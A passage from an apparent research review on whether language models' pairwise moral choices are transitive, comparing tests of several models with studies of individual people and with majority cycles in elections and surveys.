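On those 20 pairs, Grok's choice reversed when the two situations traded places, so its more likely answer was the same number whichever situation that number stood for. Yet its choices in the swapped order fit all three hypotheses, including the strict 90% version, which no other set of Grok's choices fit.

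In an extreme case, a model's choices can be transitive without depending on what the situations describe. Suppose a researcher keeps the seven situations in a fixed list and, for each pair, shows the one higher on the list first. A model that always answered "1" would always choose the higher situation, so its choices would be perfectly transitive and would rank the situations in the order of the list.

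Researchers can test separately for the effect of option order. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) score models on transitivity and also on commutativity, which means giving the same judgment when the order of the options is swapped, in *Aligning with Logic*. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes a related check on token probabilities. A model that has no preference between two options, and no tendency to choose the first, should give each label a probability of one half.

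### What averaging does to the results

Researchers often average a model's answers over orders, wordings or examples before analysing them. To see what this would change, Wasson and colleagues also averaged a model's 12 choice probabilities for each pair of principles and tested the 21 averages as a single set.

Four of the five models now fitted both the weak utility model and the random utility model, and their rankings were nearly identical:

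| | Ranking of the averaged choices, worst violation first |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Physical care, liberty, sanctity, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Physical care, liberty, sanctity, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty |
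| Llama 4 Maverick | None, because 11 of the 35 triples are circular |

The averaged rankings make the four companies' models appear to have much the same moral hierarchy, but for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking does not match the ranking from any of the model's 12 separate sets. Wasson and colleagues write that this is also true of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results list its averaged ranking for its fourth block, in both orders. The contrast is sharpest for Gemini, because none of its 12 sets fits the random utility model but their average does.

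If a language model's choices in every set fit the random utility model, the average of the sets must fit too. If the choices in one set come from a mixture of rankings and those in another set come from a different mixture, tossing a coin to decide which mixture to use creates a larger mixture, whose choice probabilities are the averages of the two sets. If some or all of the sets don't fit, the average may or may not fit.

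In practice, averaging sets that disagree makes a fit more likely, because it pulls the probabilities towards one half. If all the probabilities in a triple lie between one third and two thirds, the left side of the triangle inequality is at most 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so the triple satisfies the inequality whatever the original answers were.

The weak utility model has no such guarantee, and averaging can create a fit or destroy one. Wasson and colleagues illustrate the loss of a fit with two sets of choices among three options:

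| | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Most frequent answers | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Ranking ABC | 0.90 + 0.60 − 0.90 = 0.60 |
| Another set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 | Ranking BCA | 0.20 + 0.90 − 0 = 1.10 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Circle | 0.55 + 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.85 |

Each set fits a ranking, but the average favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. Averaging these sets also creates a fit to the random utility model, because the set with the ranking BCA breaks the triangle inequality but the average satisfies it.

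The opposite can happen with the weak utility model. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 in one set, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 in another. The most frequent answers form a circle in each set, but in opposite directions. Averaging the two sets makes all three probabilities 0.6, which gives the ranking ABC.

Averaging made cycles more common in Llama 4's choices. Its 12 separate sets of choices have a cycle rate of 3.3%, but their average has a rate of 31%, higher than coin tossing would produce. Many of its choices reversed when the two situations swapped places, so many of its averages were probably near one half, where a small difference determines which option wins.

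Wasson and colleagues call the shared hierarchy an illusory artifact of aggregation. This seems right about the fit to the random utility model, since we learn very little from that fit once the answers have been averaged. It is less clear that the ranking itself is an illusion. Researchers average over both orders to cancel a habit of choosing a particular label, and some of the hierarchy is visible in the separate sets. Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, and authority and loyalty took the bottom two places in 20.

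The ends of the hierarchy may also have a simpler explanation. Wasson and colleagues took their situations from a collection in which about 30 people had rated the wrongness of each one on a five-point scale. In every block, the physical-care situation was rated 0.8 to 1.3 points more wrong than the loyalty situation. Four models may agree that physical care matters most simply because hurting an animal or a child is worse than praising a rival town.

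Wasson and colleagues did not check whether the models would rate the situations as people do, or agree with people about which principle each one violates, so it is uncertain whether the rankings are rankings of principles. This does not affect the tests of transitivity on the separate sets, which only require checking whether seven situations have a consistent order of wrongness.

### How much other researchers pooled

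Wasson and colleagues read choices from token probabilities, a method they took from a study by Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, in press at *Computational Brain & Behavior*. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober sampled answers instead in their earlier study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025). They asked ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to choose between gambles, using Tversky's sets and two similar ones. They presented each pair in six formats, which showed the chances as fractions or percentages and the prizes with a dollar sign, with the word "dollars" or with neither.

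Within each format, they pooled ten runs in each of the two orders, for 20 answers per pair. They then compared how well a transitive hypothesis and an unrestricted one predicted the answers, and counted a violation if the unrestricted one did more than about three times better. They ran 600 such tests, half of the weak utility model and half of the random utility model, and found only 11 violations, ten of them in tests of the random utility model.

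This looks much better than the results on moral choices, but pooling the two orders may account for part of the difference. A model that always answered "Gamble 1" would choose each gamble in a pair in 10 of the 20 answers. Its choice probabilities would all be one half, which satisfies both hypotheses, even though it never compared the gambles. However, most patterns of choice do not meet the conditions for transitivity. Song and colleagues note that with five options, only 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities fit the weak utility model and 5% fit the random utility model.

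All 11 violations came from versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions, rather than from the base versions, which had only been pre-trained. Seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Song and colleagues suspect that the further training is responsible. Another possible reason is that base models often have weaker preferences, and choices close to an even split easily satisfy the triangle inequality.

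In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) tested for consistency without first pooling any answers. In October 2024, Seror asked 39 models to rate from 0 to 5 how far they agreed with five moral statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. After one round in which it could answer freely, each model completed 160 rounds in which it had to choose from a list of 100 preset combinations of the five ratings. A kind of budget limited the combinations on each list, so that moving one rating in a given direction meant moving another less.

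When a model picks one combination from a list, it reveals a preference for that combination over the others on the list. Over many rounds with overlapping lists, these preferences can form circles. Economists use an index that measures how far the budgets must shrink before all the circles disappear. Seror compared each model's index with those of 1,000 simulated respondents who picked at random from the same lists.

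Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than at least 95% of their random counterparts. Chance alone would produce about two such models, so at least some of the models had real structure in their choices. Most models' choices, however, were indistinguishable from random ones. Several models picked "Option 1" round after round, and one wrote that it was choosing at random because it had no preferences.

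The tasks are too different for the contrast between 11 violations in 600 tests and 32 failures in 39 to show the effect of pooling alone. Comparing 100 combinations of five ratings is much harder than comparing two gambles. Seror also points out that each list was a random selection, so a model with perfectly stable preferences might have looked inconsistent because its preferred combination was not on the list.

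### Larger models and firmer answers

According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. Transitivity is one of these axioms. Chawla and colleagues describe their method as fitting a single score to each option, with random noise added to each choice. All of a model's choices therefore go into one set of scores. These scores always form a ranking, so circular preferences appear only as a poor fit between the scores and the choices.

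Larger models may produce fewer circles partly because they assign higher probability to the answers they choose. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared how likely different models were to choose an action that breaks a moral rule. An early model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, often gave probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75. Larger and newer models, such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-5.1, mostly gave probabilities near 0 or 1.

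Firmer answers reduce accidental circles even if the underlying ranking is no more coherent. A model that departs from its ranking with probability e will produce circles in e(1 − e) of triples, the same formula as for a person who makes mistakes. This gives 21% of triples when e is 30%, and about 2% when e is 2%. A falling cycle rate in sampled answers is therefore weak evidence that larger models have better-organised values.

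This does not explain the differences in the test by Wasson and colleagues, because they counted cycles in each model's more likely answers, which excludes random departures. DeepSeek's answers were never firm enough for the 90% test, but it had the second-lowest cycle rate.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. Wasson and colleagues switched this off because they could not extract token probabilities after a model had deliberated. They also left out Anthropic's Claude models, which do not provide token probabilities. They mention earlier findings that models can reach a different conclusion when they elaborate before answering. Their results therefore describe the immediate answers of models from early 2026 or before.

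*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning and tested transitivity with sets of three options, some of them moral. In one set, the options are to save a life by lying, cause a death by telling the truth, or cause a death by staying silent. The model compared each pair and could answer "Indifferent". The paper scored each set separately, without first averaging choices, and then calculated the share that was transitive.

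Models that reasoned first complied more with transitivity and three other axioms of rational choice. These were small models, such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B. The example is also easier than the choices in the test by Wasson and colleagues, because one option saves a life and the other two do not. Reasoning could help a model notice this difference and apply it to every pair, but it may help less when each option violates a different principle and there is nothing to count.

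Prompts could still influence a model's choices even when it used reasoning. Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer as a frightened person and offered it a choice between an action that would certainly save one life and another that would save either three or five. The model wrote in its reasoning that the second action would save more lives on average, but it chose the first. Across their tests, emotional prompts made models modestly less consistent.

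Chawla and colleagues tested seven openly available models, including some that reason before answering, and found inconsistency in all of them. Their moral questions came from the Moral Machine, a well-known experiment about self-driving cars. Each model had to choose which person the car should sacrifice in every pair from a set of 50 people, who differed in characteristics such as age, sex and profession. For instance, the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

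Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than the weak utility model. If a model chooses A over B and B over C, each at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. This holds whenever the choices come from a single set of scores, with the same kind of random noise added to each option's score. They call that hypothesis a random utility model, but it is narrower than the one Wasson and colleagues tested, which allows any mixture of rankings.

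Their main analysis pooled four wordings and both orders. To check whether pooling had caused the violations, they repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and the violations remained. On the moral questions, the typical model's probabilities fell short of the condition by an average of 3 to 9 percentage points more than a single noisy ranking would predict. Of the seven models, OLMo 3 7B Think, which reasons before answering, had the largest excess, and GPT-OSS 20B had the smallest.

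Choices can violate this condition without forming a circle. Bob's adviser, who chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time, would violate it even though the majority choices fit the ranking ABC. So these results do not contradict the finding that reasoning makes circular triples rarer. They show that one ranking plus simple noise does not adequately describe these models, even with a fixed wording and order.

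Chawla and colleagues then compared a single ranking with a mixture of up to five, each with its own noise, by predicting choices on pairs they had held back. The mixture usually predicted as well or better, with some of the largest gains on the moral questions. This is compatible with the random utility model's poor results in Wasson and colleagues' test, which required the model to match every probability exactly. A mixture can be a better approximation than a single ranking without meeting that requirement.

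The number of rankings in the mixture varied widely between models. On the moral questions, Gemma 4 31B needed only one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, used almost all five. Some of the variety in DeepSeek-R1's moral choices may come from confusion rather than competing values. Four of the seven models also needed at least two rankings when asked which of two US cities has more people, a question with a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third of 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most.

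## What a comparison with individual people would show

Wasson and colleagues modelled their test on an experiment with people. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) tested whether each of 28 people's moral choices were transitive. Everyone's answers were consistent with both the weak utility model and the random utility model, and a Bayesian comparison favoured the random utility model. A stricter version of the weak utility model, which lets people depart from their ranking only rarely, did poorly. People's moral choices therefore varied a good deal, but in ways that transitive preferences can explain.

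The language models look much worse than these people, since only 36 of their 60 sets of choices fit the weak utility model and only 13 fit the random utility model. However, the test of the people treated answers differently from the test of the models, which may account for much of the gap. The sample of people is also small. If 10% of a population had circular moral preferences, a random sample of 28 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

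### Other tests of people's moral choices

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, gave 1,745 American adults a dilemma about a war that one country is certain to win. By bombing civilians, that country can make its enemy surrender sooner, which saves more soldiers than it kills civilians. Each person judged 21 scenarios with different numbers of lives at stake, each time choosing the outcome that felt morally right from two to seven options. They did this for two versions of the story. In one, neither the civilians nor the soldiers wanted the war. In the other, either the civilians supported it or the soldiers had volunteered.

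These choices can be circular even if nobody compares the same two outcomes twice. One scenario offers a choice between sparing 2 million civilians and saving 7 million soldiers, with a compromise in between. Another offers a choice between sparing 4 million civilians and saving 7 million soldiers. Someone who spares the civilians in the first scenario and saves the soldiers in the second has ranked sparing 2 million civilians above saving 7 million soldiers, and saving 7 million soldiers above sparing 4 million civilians. Sparing 4 million civilians must be better than sparing 2 million, so these judgments are circular. Economists call the rule against such contradictions the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

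Over 21 scenarios, a person can violate the axiom up to 152 times. No violations occurred for 71% of people in the version where nobody wanted the war, 77% when the civilians supported the war, and 78% when the soldiers had volunteered. In every version, 94% of people had seven violations or fewer, whereas simulated respondents who chose at random had a median of 61. People also did better than simulated respondents who were consistent apart from one random mistake. Only 39% of those simulated respondents had no violations in the first version.

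Some of this consistency was easy to achieve. A fifth of the participants (367 people) gave the same extreme answer every time, such as never sacrificing any civilians, which cannot violate the axiom. But most people chose a compromise at least once, and 59% of them still had no violations in the version where nobody wanted the war.

Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018) found in *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments* that people's moral choices can also be circular. They asked which of two groups of patients a health service should treat. Option A raises 48 people from 0.95 to 1 on a scale where 1 is full health. Option B raises 27 people from 0.91 to 1. B helps people who are worse off, and its total benefit is slightly larger (27 × 0.09 = 2.43, compared with 48 × 0.05 = 2.40). But the difference in health between the groups looks small and the difference in their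 size looks large, so many people choose A.

The experiment had five such options, A to E, each treating fewer people than the one before but for a slightly worse condition. Voorhoeve and colleagues expected some participants to choose A over B and B over C because the health differences looked small, but C over A because the difference between those two was large enough to notice. Tversky looked for the same kind of circle with gambles.

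Participants answered every question three times. Of the 79 people in the analysis, 47 (59.5%) made no circular choices, 28 (35.4%) made circular choices of the predicted kind, and four (5.1%) made circular choices of another kind. Mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the predicted circles. Many other participants always helped whoever was worst off, which gives the ranking CBA. If someone with this ranking mistakenly chooses A over C, the result is a circle in the opposite direction to the predicted one. The predicted circle takes two mistakes, so it should be rarer than the opposite circle unless people make far more mistakes on the close pairs (A and B, and B and C).

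If 35% of people made circular choices in every moral test, a sample of 28 would almost certainly include some of them. The results of the study of 28 people therefore probably differ because of the options and the method of testing. Voorhoeve and colleagues chose options that differ in small numerical steps, whereas a cruel act and a disloyal joke do not differ along any obvious scale. People do not have a single rate of circular moral choices, so a fair comparison has to give people and models the same options.

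### Matching like with like

The comparison also has to treat the model's and people's answers in the same way. A researcher can use one reply to each question, use the most frequent reply when a question is repeated, or pool replies to different questions about the same two principles. These methods can produce different cycle rates for the same respondent.

| What counts as an answer | People | Models |
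|---|---|---|
| One reply to each question | Guzmán and colleagues: 71–78% had no violations | Seror: 7 of 39 were clearly more consistent than random choice |
| Most frequent reply to the same question | Voorhoeve and colleagues: 60% had no circular choices | Wasson and colleagues, separate sets: 60% had no cycles |
| Replies pooled over different situations | Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, probably: 28 of 28 fit both models of transitivity | Wasson and colleagues, averaged sets: 4 of 5 fit both |

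Even within a row, the figures are comparable only if the tasks are. Seror's models had to choose among 100 combinations of ratings, which is much harder than choosing among seven outcomes of a war. The two figures of 60% in the middle row match by coincidence, because only one of the experiments used options meant to produce circles. Also in that row, Voorhoeve and colleagues varied which option appeared on the left, while each separate set from a model has a fixed order. Averaging a model's two orders but keeping the six blocks of situations apart would give a closer match, but Wasson and colleagues do not report that result.

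The 28 people are in the bottom row because their answers were probably pooled over different situations. Wasson and colleagues cite the study as an example of aggregating "across items, conditions, or blocks", without saying which. Situations seem the most likely because the study ranked moral principles, and testing one person requires many answers about each pair of principles. Someone who saw the same two sentences over and over would soon be repeating an earlier answer.

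If so, it is fair to compare the 28 people with the models' averaged results, and four of the five models fit both hypotheses on average. Llama 4 does not, but with so few models this could be chance. If one of the 33 respondents fails at random, there is a 15% probability that it is one of the five models. The averaged choices also resemble the people's in other ways. None of the five averages passes the strict 90% version of the weak utility model, and people did poorly on a strict version too. Most people judged violations of physical care the worst and violations of loyalty the least bad, as did the four models that fit both hypotheses.

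But if pooling made the models look more consistent than they were, it could have done the same for the people. Someone might rank the principles one way when the story is about cats and exams, and another way when it is about ponies and football. Guzmán and colleagues found that 78% of people changed some of their judgments when the civilians or soldiers became willing participants, although most people remained consistent within each version of the story. Averaging over such changes can make choices fit the random utility model, as it did for Gemini. So the fit for all 28 people does not rule out circles in their choices about particular situations.

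The 28 people belong in the middle row if they instead answered the same questions repeatedly and the researchers kept different situations separate. The models would then compare less well with people, but the tests would still differ in that only the human test allows for sampling error. A person whose choices are slightly circular can therefore pass where a model with the same probabilities fails.

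This mismatch would be easy to remove because Wasson and colleagues have published the choice probabilities for all 60 sets. A researcher could use them to simulate, say, 20 answers per pair and then apply the test used for people, much as Song and colleagues did with sampled answers about gambles.

The comparison also depends on whether respondents can call two options equal. *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* reports on 94 students who judged which of two motives was more important, or whether the two were equally important. On average, 4% of their triples were intransitive, compared with 1.9% in the separate sets from language models, but both rates are between 7% and 8% of what random answers would give. With three possible answers, 14 of the 27 patterns for each triple are intransitive, so random answers would produce a rate of 52%, compared with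 25% when there are only two answers.

### Three cycles in a person and three in a model

Suppose someone has one firm ranking of seven moral violations but answers against it in 10% of pairs. If the mistakes are independent, each triple has a probability of e(1 − e) of being circular, where e is the error rate, so about three of the 35 triples will be circular on average. About 78% of such people would produce at least one circle in the 21 questions and fail an all-or-nothing test, although their preferences are transitive.

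The separate sets from the five language models had an average of 0.65 circular triples each, compared with the person's three. The model figure is based on the more likely answer for every pair, which removes random variation that remains in the person's figure, so the comparison does not show that the models were nearly five times as coherent.

Asking the person repeatedly and taking their most frequent answers brings the two measures closer together:

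| Times the person answers each question | Expected circular triples with 10% mistakes | With 20% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row corresponds to the model's more likely answer. As Wasson and colleagues point out, a model's probabilities are the same each time if the wording and settings stay the same, so there is no sampling error in which answer is more likely. A few slips would produce about three circular triples in one person's single run through the questions, but three in a model's more likely answers need another explanation.

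Nine of the models' separate sets had more than one circular triple. Together these nine had 24, so at least one had three or more. The models may really have circular preferences among those situations. Alternatively, a habit of choosing a particular label may have reversed one or two answers, or the probabilities may have been so close to one half that a trivial detail of wording decided the answer. Swapping the order of the situations would help to identify a label habit, and the probabilities would show a near-tie.

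Repeating questions may also uncover circular preferences in people that a shorter test would miss. Birnbaum (2021) asked people to make each choice between gambles 60 times, over 30 sessions. Most participants' data were consistent with transitivity, but seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time. The study used gambles designed to produce such preferences, so this rate is not typical.

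### A respondent without memory

One could object that a model tested this way is not a single respondent. A person remembers earlier answers and can make later ones fit them, but Song and colleagues ran every question separately, in what they call a "memory-less environment", and Wasson and colleagues used a separate prompt for each pair. On this view, 21 answers from a model are like one answer from each of 21 people, so we should not be surprised if some of them form circles.

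However, most people probably don't stay consistent by remembering their earlier answers. Guzmán and colleagues argue that such memory could not explain their results. Their scenarios contain 29 different outcomes, so a person who checked each new choice against all the earlier ones might have to keep track of 435 relations between outcomes. A person could instead apply a simple rule every time, such as counting one civilian as worth two soldiers, but then the consistency would come from a lasting view about the value of lives rather than from remembered answers. A language model can have lasting tendencies too, because its parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next.

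Researchers often try to stop people from relying on memory. Keswani and colleagues changed the order of the facts about each kidney patient, and which patient appeared on the left, so that participants would not recognise the repeated pairs. If people had to remember their earlier answers to count as single respondents, these precautions would make the human results meaningless.

A stronger version of the objection is that a model may adopt a different outlook in each conversation, like Jim's adviser on different days. If so, its choice probabilities would fit the random utility model. In 47 of the 60 sets they did not, although some may have come close to fitting. So changing outlooks can't fully explain the results, unless the question itself influences which outlook the model adopts. For example, a question about a cruel boy might evoke a different kind of moral adviser than a question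 about a disloyal ambassador.

Researchers could test this by asking all 21 questions in one conversation, in a random order, and comparing the answers with those from separate conversations. A single conversation is closer to a person answering in one sitting, while separate conversations are closer to asking someone on different days. People also change some of their answers from day to day, as they did with 6–20% of their answers about kidney patients. If the circles disappeared in a single conversation, the model might be keeping to one outlook or just fitting its answers to the earlier ones it could see, and people may do either as well.

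The right version of the test also depends on how people will use the model. For a doctor who discusses all three patients in one conversation, the relevant test is the one run within a single conversation. A doctor who opens a new conversation for each decision needs the test with separate conversations, because the model has no memory of its earlier answers.

### If the model's rate is higher, equal or lower

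Once a researcher has given people and a model the same options, and pooled and tested their answers in the same way, the next step is to find where the model falls among the people, because an average doesn't show how much they differ. In the study of motives, individual rates of intransitivity ranged from 0 to 55%, with an average of 4%. A model with a rate of 10% on the same task would be less consistent than the average student but well within the human range.

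Each model also counts as one respondent. The 12 sets from GPT-5.2 are 12 tests of the same model, so the 60 sets from five models are not comparable to a sample of 60 people. Testing more situations would measure these five models more precisely, but would provide little evidence about other models.

If a model's cycle rate is higher than nearly everyone's, the model is a less coherent adviser than a person. A hospital that asked it to compare patients two at a time would get answers that fit no order of priority more often than if it asked one doctor. But the rate does not show the cause of the cycles, which could be a majority cycle in the training text, a circular way of choosing that the model picked up from some individuals, or a habit of choosing the first option.

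An equal rate would mean that the model is about as coherent as a typical person, but not that the two make moral choices in the same way. A person and a model could each have three circular triples out of 35 without having any of them in common. Giving the model the health choices from the experiment by Voorhoeve and colleagues would be more informative, because it would show whether the model's circles run in the same direction as people's. If they did, the model might share the human habit of ignoring small differences. We still wouldn't know whether it had learned this habit from people's writing or developed it because of its own trouble with small numerical differences.

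A lower rate would make the model a more coherent adviser than most people, though not necessarily a better one. A model that always minimised deaths and a model that always refused to bomb civilians would both satisfy the axiom throughout the war dilemma. The two models would give opposite advice in every scenario, and most participants would disagree with both at least some of the time. A low rate also would not show that the people who wrote the training text agreed with one another, because a model that had learned a single score for each option would have no cycles however much those people disagreed.

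## What a comparison with the population's majority would show

A model can copy circular majority preferences only where a majority has them, so it matters how often real majority preferences are circular. Most of the evidence comes from elections. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) examined 253 national elections in 59 countries, using surveys in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates from 0 to 10. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and counted how many people preferred each party or candidate to each of the others.

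None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a majority cycle that left it without an overall winner. One of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, did. To see how secure this result was, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples at random from the Peruvian respondents, and only about 26% of the samples had a cycle. When they gave more weight to under-represented groups of voters, none of the 10,000 samples had one. Across all the elections, including contests between less popular parties, five of 8,099 triples were circular (0.06%).

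Other large collections of ratings give similar rates. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) reports 206 majority cycles in 181,579 triples of politicians (0.11%), based on ratings collected regularly from German survey respondents between 1977 and 2019. It also describes an analysis of Netflix film ratings in which 0.04–0.06% of triples were circular. If every ranking were equally common, the rate would be about 8.8%.

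According to Song, a 2014 review by Van Deemen counted only 47 studies of majority cycles, covering 265 elections. The review concluded that the practical importance of these cycles was still unsettled. Barbaro and Kurella attribute this largely to a lack of reliable data. Their own study applies a single method to almost as many elections, so the question now looks close to settled for national elections.

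Majority cycles sometimes occur. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reports one from a poll in which Danish voters compared possible prime ministers two at a time. The large studies used ratings instead, which guarantee that each respondent's preferences are transitive. Majority cycles might be more common if researchers asked people about each pair directly, as they do with language models.

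### Majorities on moral questions

A search found no similar counts on moral questions. Researchers have collected suitable data, but they have mostly fitted it with models that rule out a majority cycle by assumption.

The largest collection comes from the Moral Machine website. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors, who each compared possible outcomes of accidents with self-driving cars. They estimated how much each voter cared about features such as the number and age of the victims, and combined the estimates into one model of society's preferences. This model gives every outcome a typical utility, and they proved that the outcome with the highest utility wins, or at least ties, under all the common voting rules. The model's majorities always follow the order of the utilities,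 even if the visitors' own majorities were circular.

A study of kidney allocation has the same limitation. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people about eight types of patient and fitted one weight to each type. The weights can't show whether the majority was circular on any of the 56 possible triples of types, though the original answers could.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) treats 137 countries as voters and gives each one weights for 24 moral features, fitted to Moral Machine data. The method guarantees that each country's preferences are transitive, but the majority's could still be circular. That majority would be of countries rather than people, and each country's weights hide the disagreement among its people.

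Some evidence suggests a majority cycle on abortion among legislators. After a Supreme Court decision in 1988, the Canadian government tried and failed to pass a new abortion law. Flanagan (1997), in *The Staying Power of the Legislative Status Quo*, attributes the failure to circular opinion in both houses of Parliament. Parliamentary procedure favoured leaving the law as it was, because members did not vote on that option until the last stage. But Flanagan had to infer members' preferences from their votes and speeches, and legislators are not a random sample of the public.

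Gaubatz (1995), in *Intervention and Intransitivity*, argues that American opinion on what to do before the 1991 Gulf War may also have been circular. The argument relies on earlier descriptions of how Americans' foreign policy attitudes differ, not on a poll on each pair of options.

### Why moral options might differ from parties

People's opinions of parties depend heavily on how close each party is to them on a left–right scale, so few people rank the party in the middle last. In the Dutch election of 2017, fewer than 20% of respondents ranked the centre-left party D66 below both GreenLeft and the conservative VVD, and about 80% had single-peaked preferences over the three parties. Black's condition requires everyone to have such preferences, but 80% is enough to make a cycle unlikely.

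Patients A, B and C have no obvious order of this kind. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that when options vary on several dimensions, majority cycles can generally be expected to include almost all the options. A series of majority votes can then lead from nearly any option to nearly any other.

Conflicting criteria can produce cycles in practice too. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures of AI models, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, as if they were voters. People who each judged patients by a single moral principle would resemble these measures. On a well-known test of knowledge, majority votes among sets of three measures produced at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects. However, the search covered many combinations of measures and models, and a subject counted if it had even one cycle, so this result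 does not mean that 51 in 57 combinations were circular.

Several dimensions don't guarantee that the majority's preferences will contain a cycle. McKelvey's theorem is about a continuous space with infinitely many options, and a handful of options from that space may contain no cycle. Barbaro and Kurella found that 83% of the elections they studied needed two or three dimensions to describe voters' preferences, yet almost none had a cycle.

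Song describes a standard model that helps explain this. Each voter has an ideal point in a space with two or more dimensions and prefers options closer to it. If the ideal points form a bell-shaped cloud, the option nearer the cloud's centre wins every pairwise vote in a large population, so the majority's preferences are transitive. The majority's preferences can be circular only if opinion is distributed less evenly.

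We can say exactly how. First remove pairs of people with opposite rankings, since their votes cancel. Let x be the share who rank the options ABC minus the share who rank them CBA. Define y in the same way for BCA and its reverse, ACB, and z for CAB and its reverse, BAC. The margins of the three votes are then

- A over B: x + z − y
- B over C: x + y − z
- C over A: y + z − x

All three are positive only if x, y and z are each smaller than the sum of the other two, which also means that x, y and z must all be above zero. So a cycle needs three camps with the hospital rankings, as Feld and Grofman also note in *Partial single peakedness*. It also needs each camp to be smaller than the other two combined after the cancelling.

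The Dutch election shows why a cycle is unlikely when one camp is small. Among 938 respondents, GreenLeft lost to the VVD by only 8 votes, and the VVD lost to D66 by only 15. Reversing both results would have produced a cycle. But only about 50 people were in the camp that would help reverse both, those who ranked GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 third. A new random sample would be very unlikely to include enough additional people from that camp.

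The majority's moral preferences may therefore be circular more often than its political preferences, especially when large groups prioritize different principles, though how much more often is unknown.

### Why a model's cycle needs a matching human one

The test by Wasson and colleagues has six blocks of seven situations, which make 210 triples. If majorities on moral questions were circular as rarely as majorities on German politicians, we would expect about 0.2 circular triples among the 210, so most likely none. Nearly all of the 39 circular triples in the models' separate sets would then need another explanation, such as a habit of choosing a particular label. If majorities on moral questions were circular 8.8% of the time, we would expect about 18 circular triples, and copying the majority would be a much more plausible explanation.

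If a model's circular preferences occurred in the same triples as the majority's and ran in the same direction, that would be evidence that the model was copying the majority. A similar cycle rate alone would not be enough. Suppose a model and a human majority each had 18 circular triples out of 210, with no connection between them. On average, they would have 1.5 circular triples in common, and in half of those the circles would run in opposite directions.

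A direct check would therefore start with the human majority on the same 210 triples. The average wrongness ratings supplied with the situations can't show a majority cycle. The study of 28 people could give a first estimate for the seven principles, since testing each person's transitivity requires choices on every pair. But with so few people, many of the majorities would be narrow.

### Near-even votes

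Narrow majorities can create false cycles, especially when different people judge each pair. If a population is evenly split on all three pairs and a separate random sample votes on each, the results are like three independent coin tosses, and the chance of a cycle is 1/4. If the same large sample ranks all three options, and every ranking is equally common in the population, the chance is only about 8.8%, because no individual's ranking can contain a cycle.

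The difference can be even larger when the population's majority is slight. Suppose 51% rank the options ABC and 49% rank them CBA. With a different sample of 101 people for each pair, each vote goes against the population's majority about 42% of the time, so the results form a false circle with probability 0.42 × 0.58, or about 24%. Increasing each sample to 10,001 people reduces that chance to about 2%. If the same 101 people vote on all three pairs, the results can never form a circle, because the larger group in the sample wins every vote.

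This matters for data such as the Moral Machine's, where each visitor made on average only 14 of a vast number of possible comparisons, so the people who judged A against B are mostly not those who judged B against C. A researcher who counted majority cycles in these data would have to check, as Barbaro and Kurella did, how often each cycle reappears in new random samples. The blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible* makes the related argument that moral intuitions are circular about as often as mistakes alone would make them, and so provide little evidence that moral truth itself is circular.

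### Which people to ask

The majority's ranking also depends on whom the researcher asks. In *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, Regenwetter and colleagues found that samples from election surveys were more likely to have the wrong majority ranking than a circular one. In a German survey from 1976, even a random sample of 2,000 people had only about an 81% chance of having the same winning party as the full survey, while the chance of a cycle was essentially zero. In the Peruvian election, reweighting the same respondents removed a cycle.

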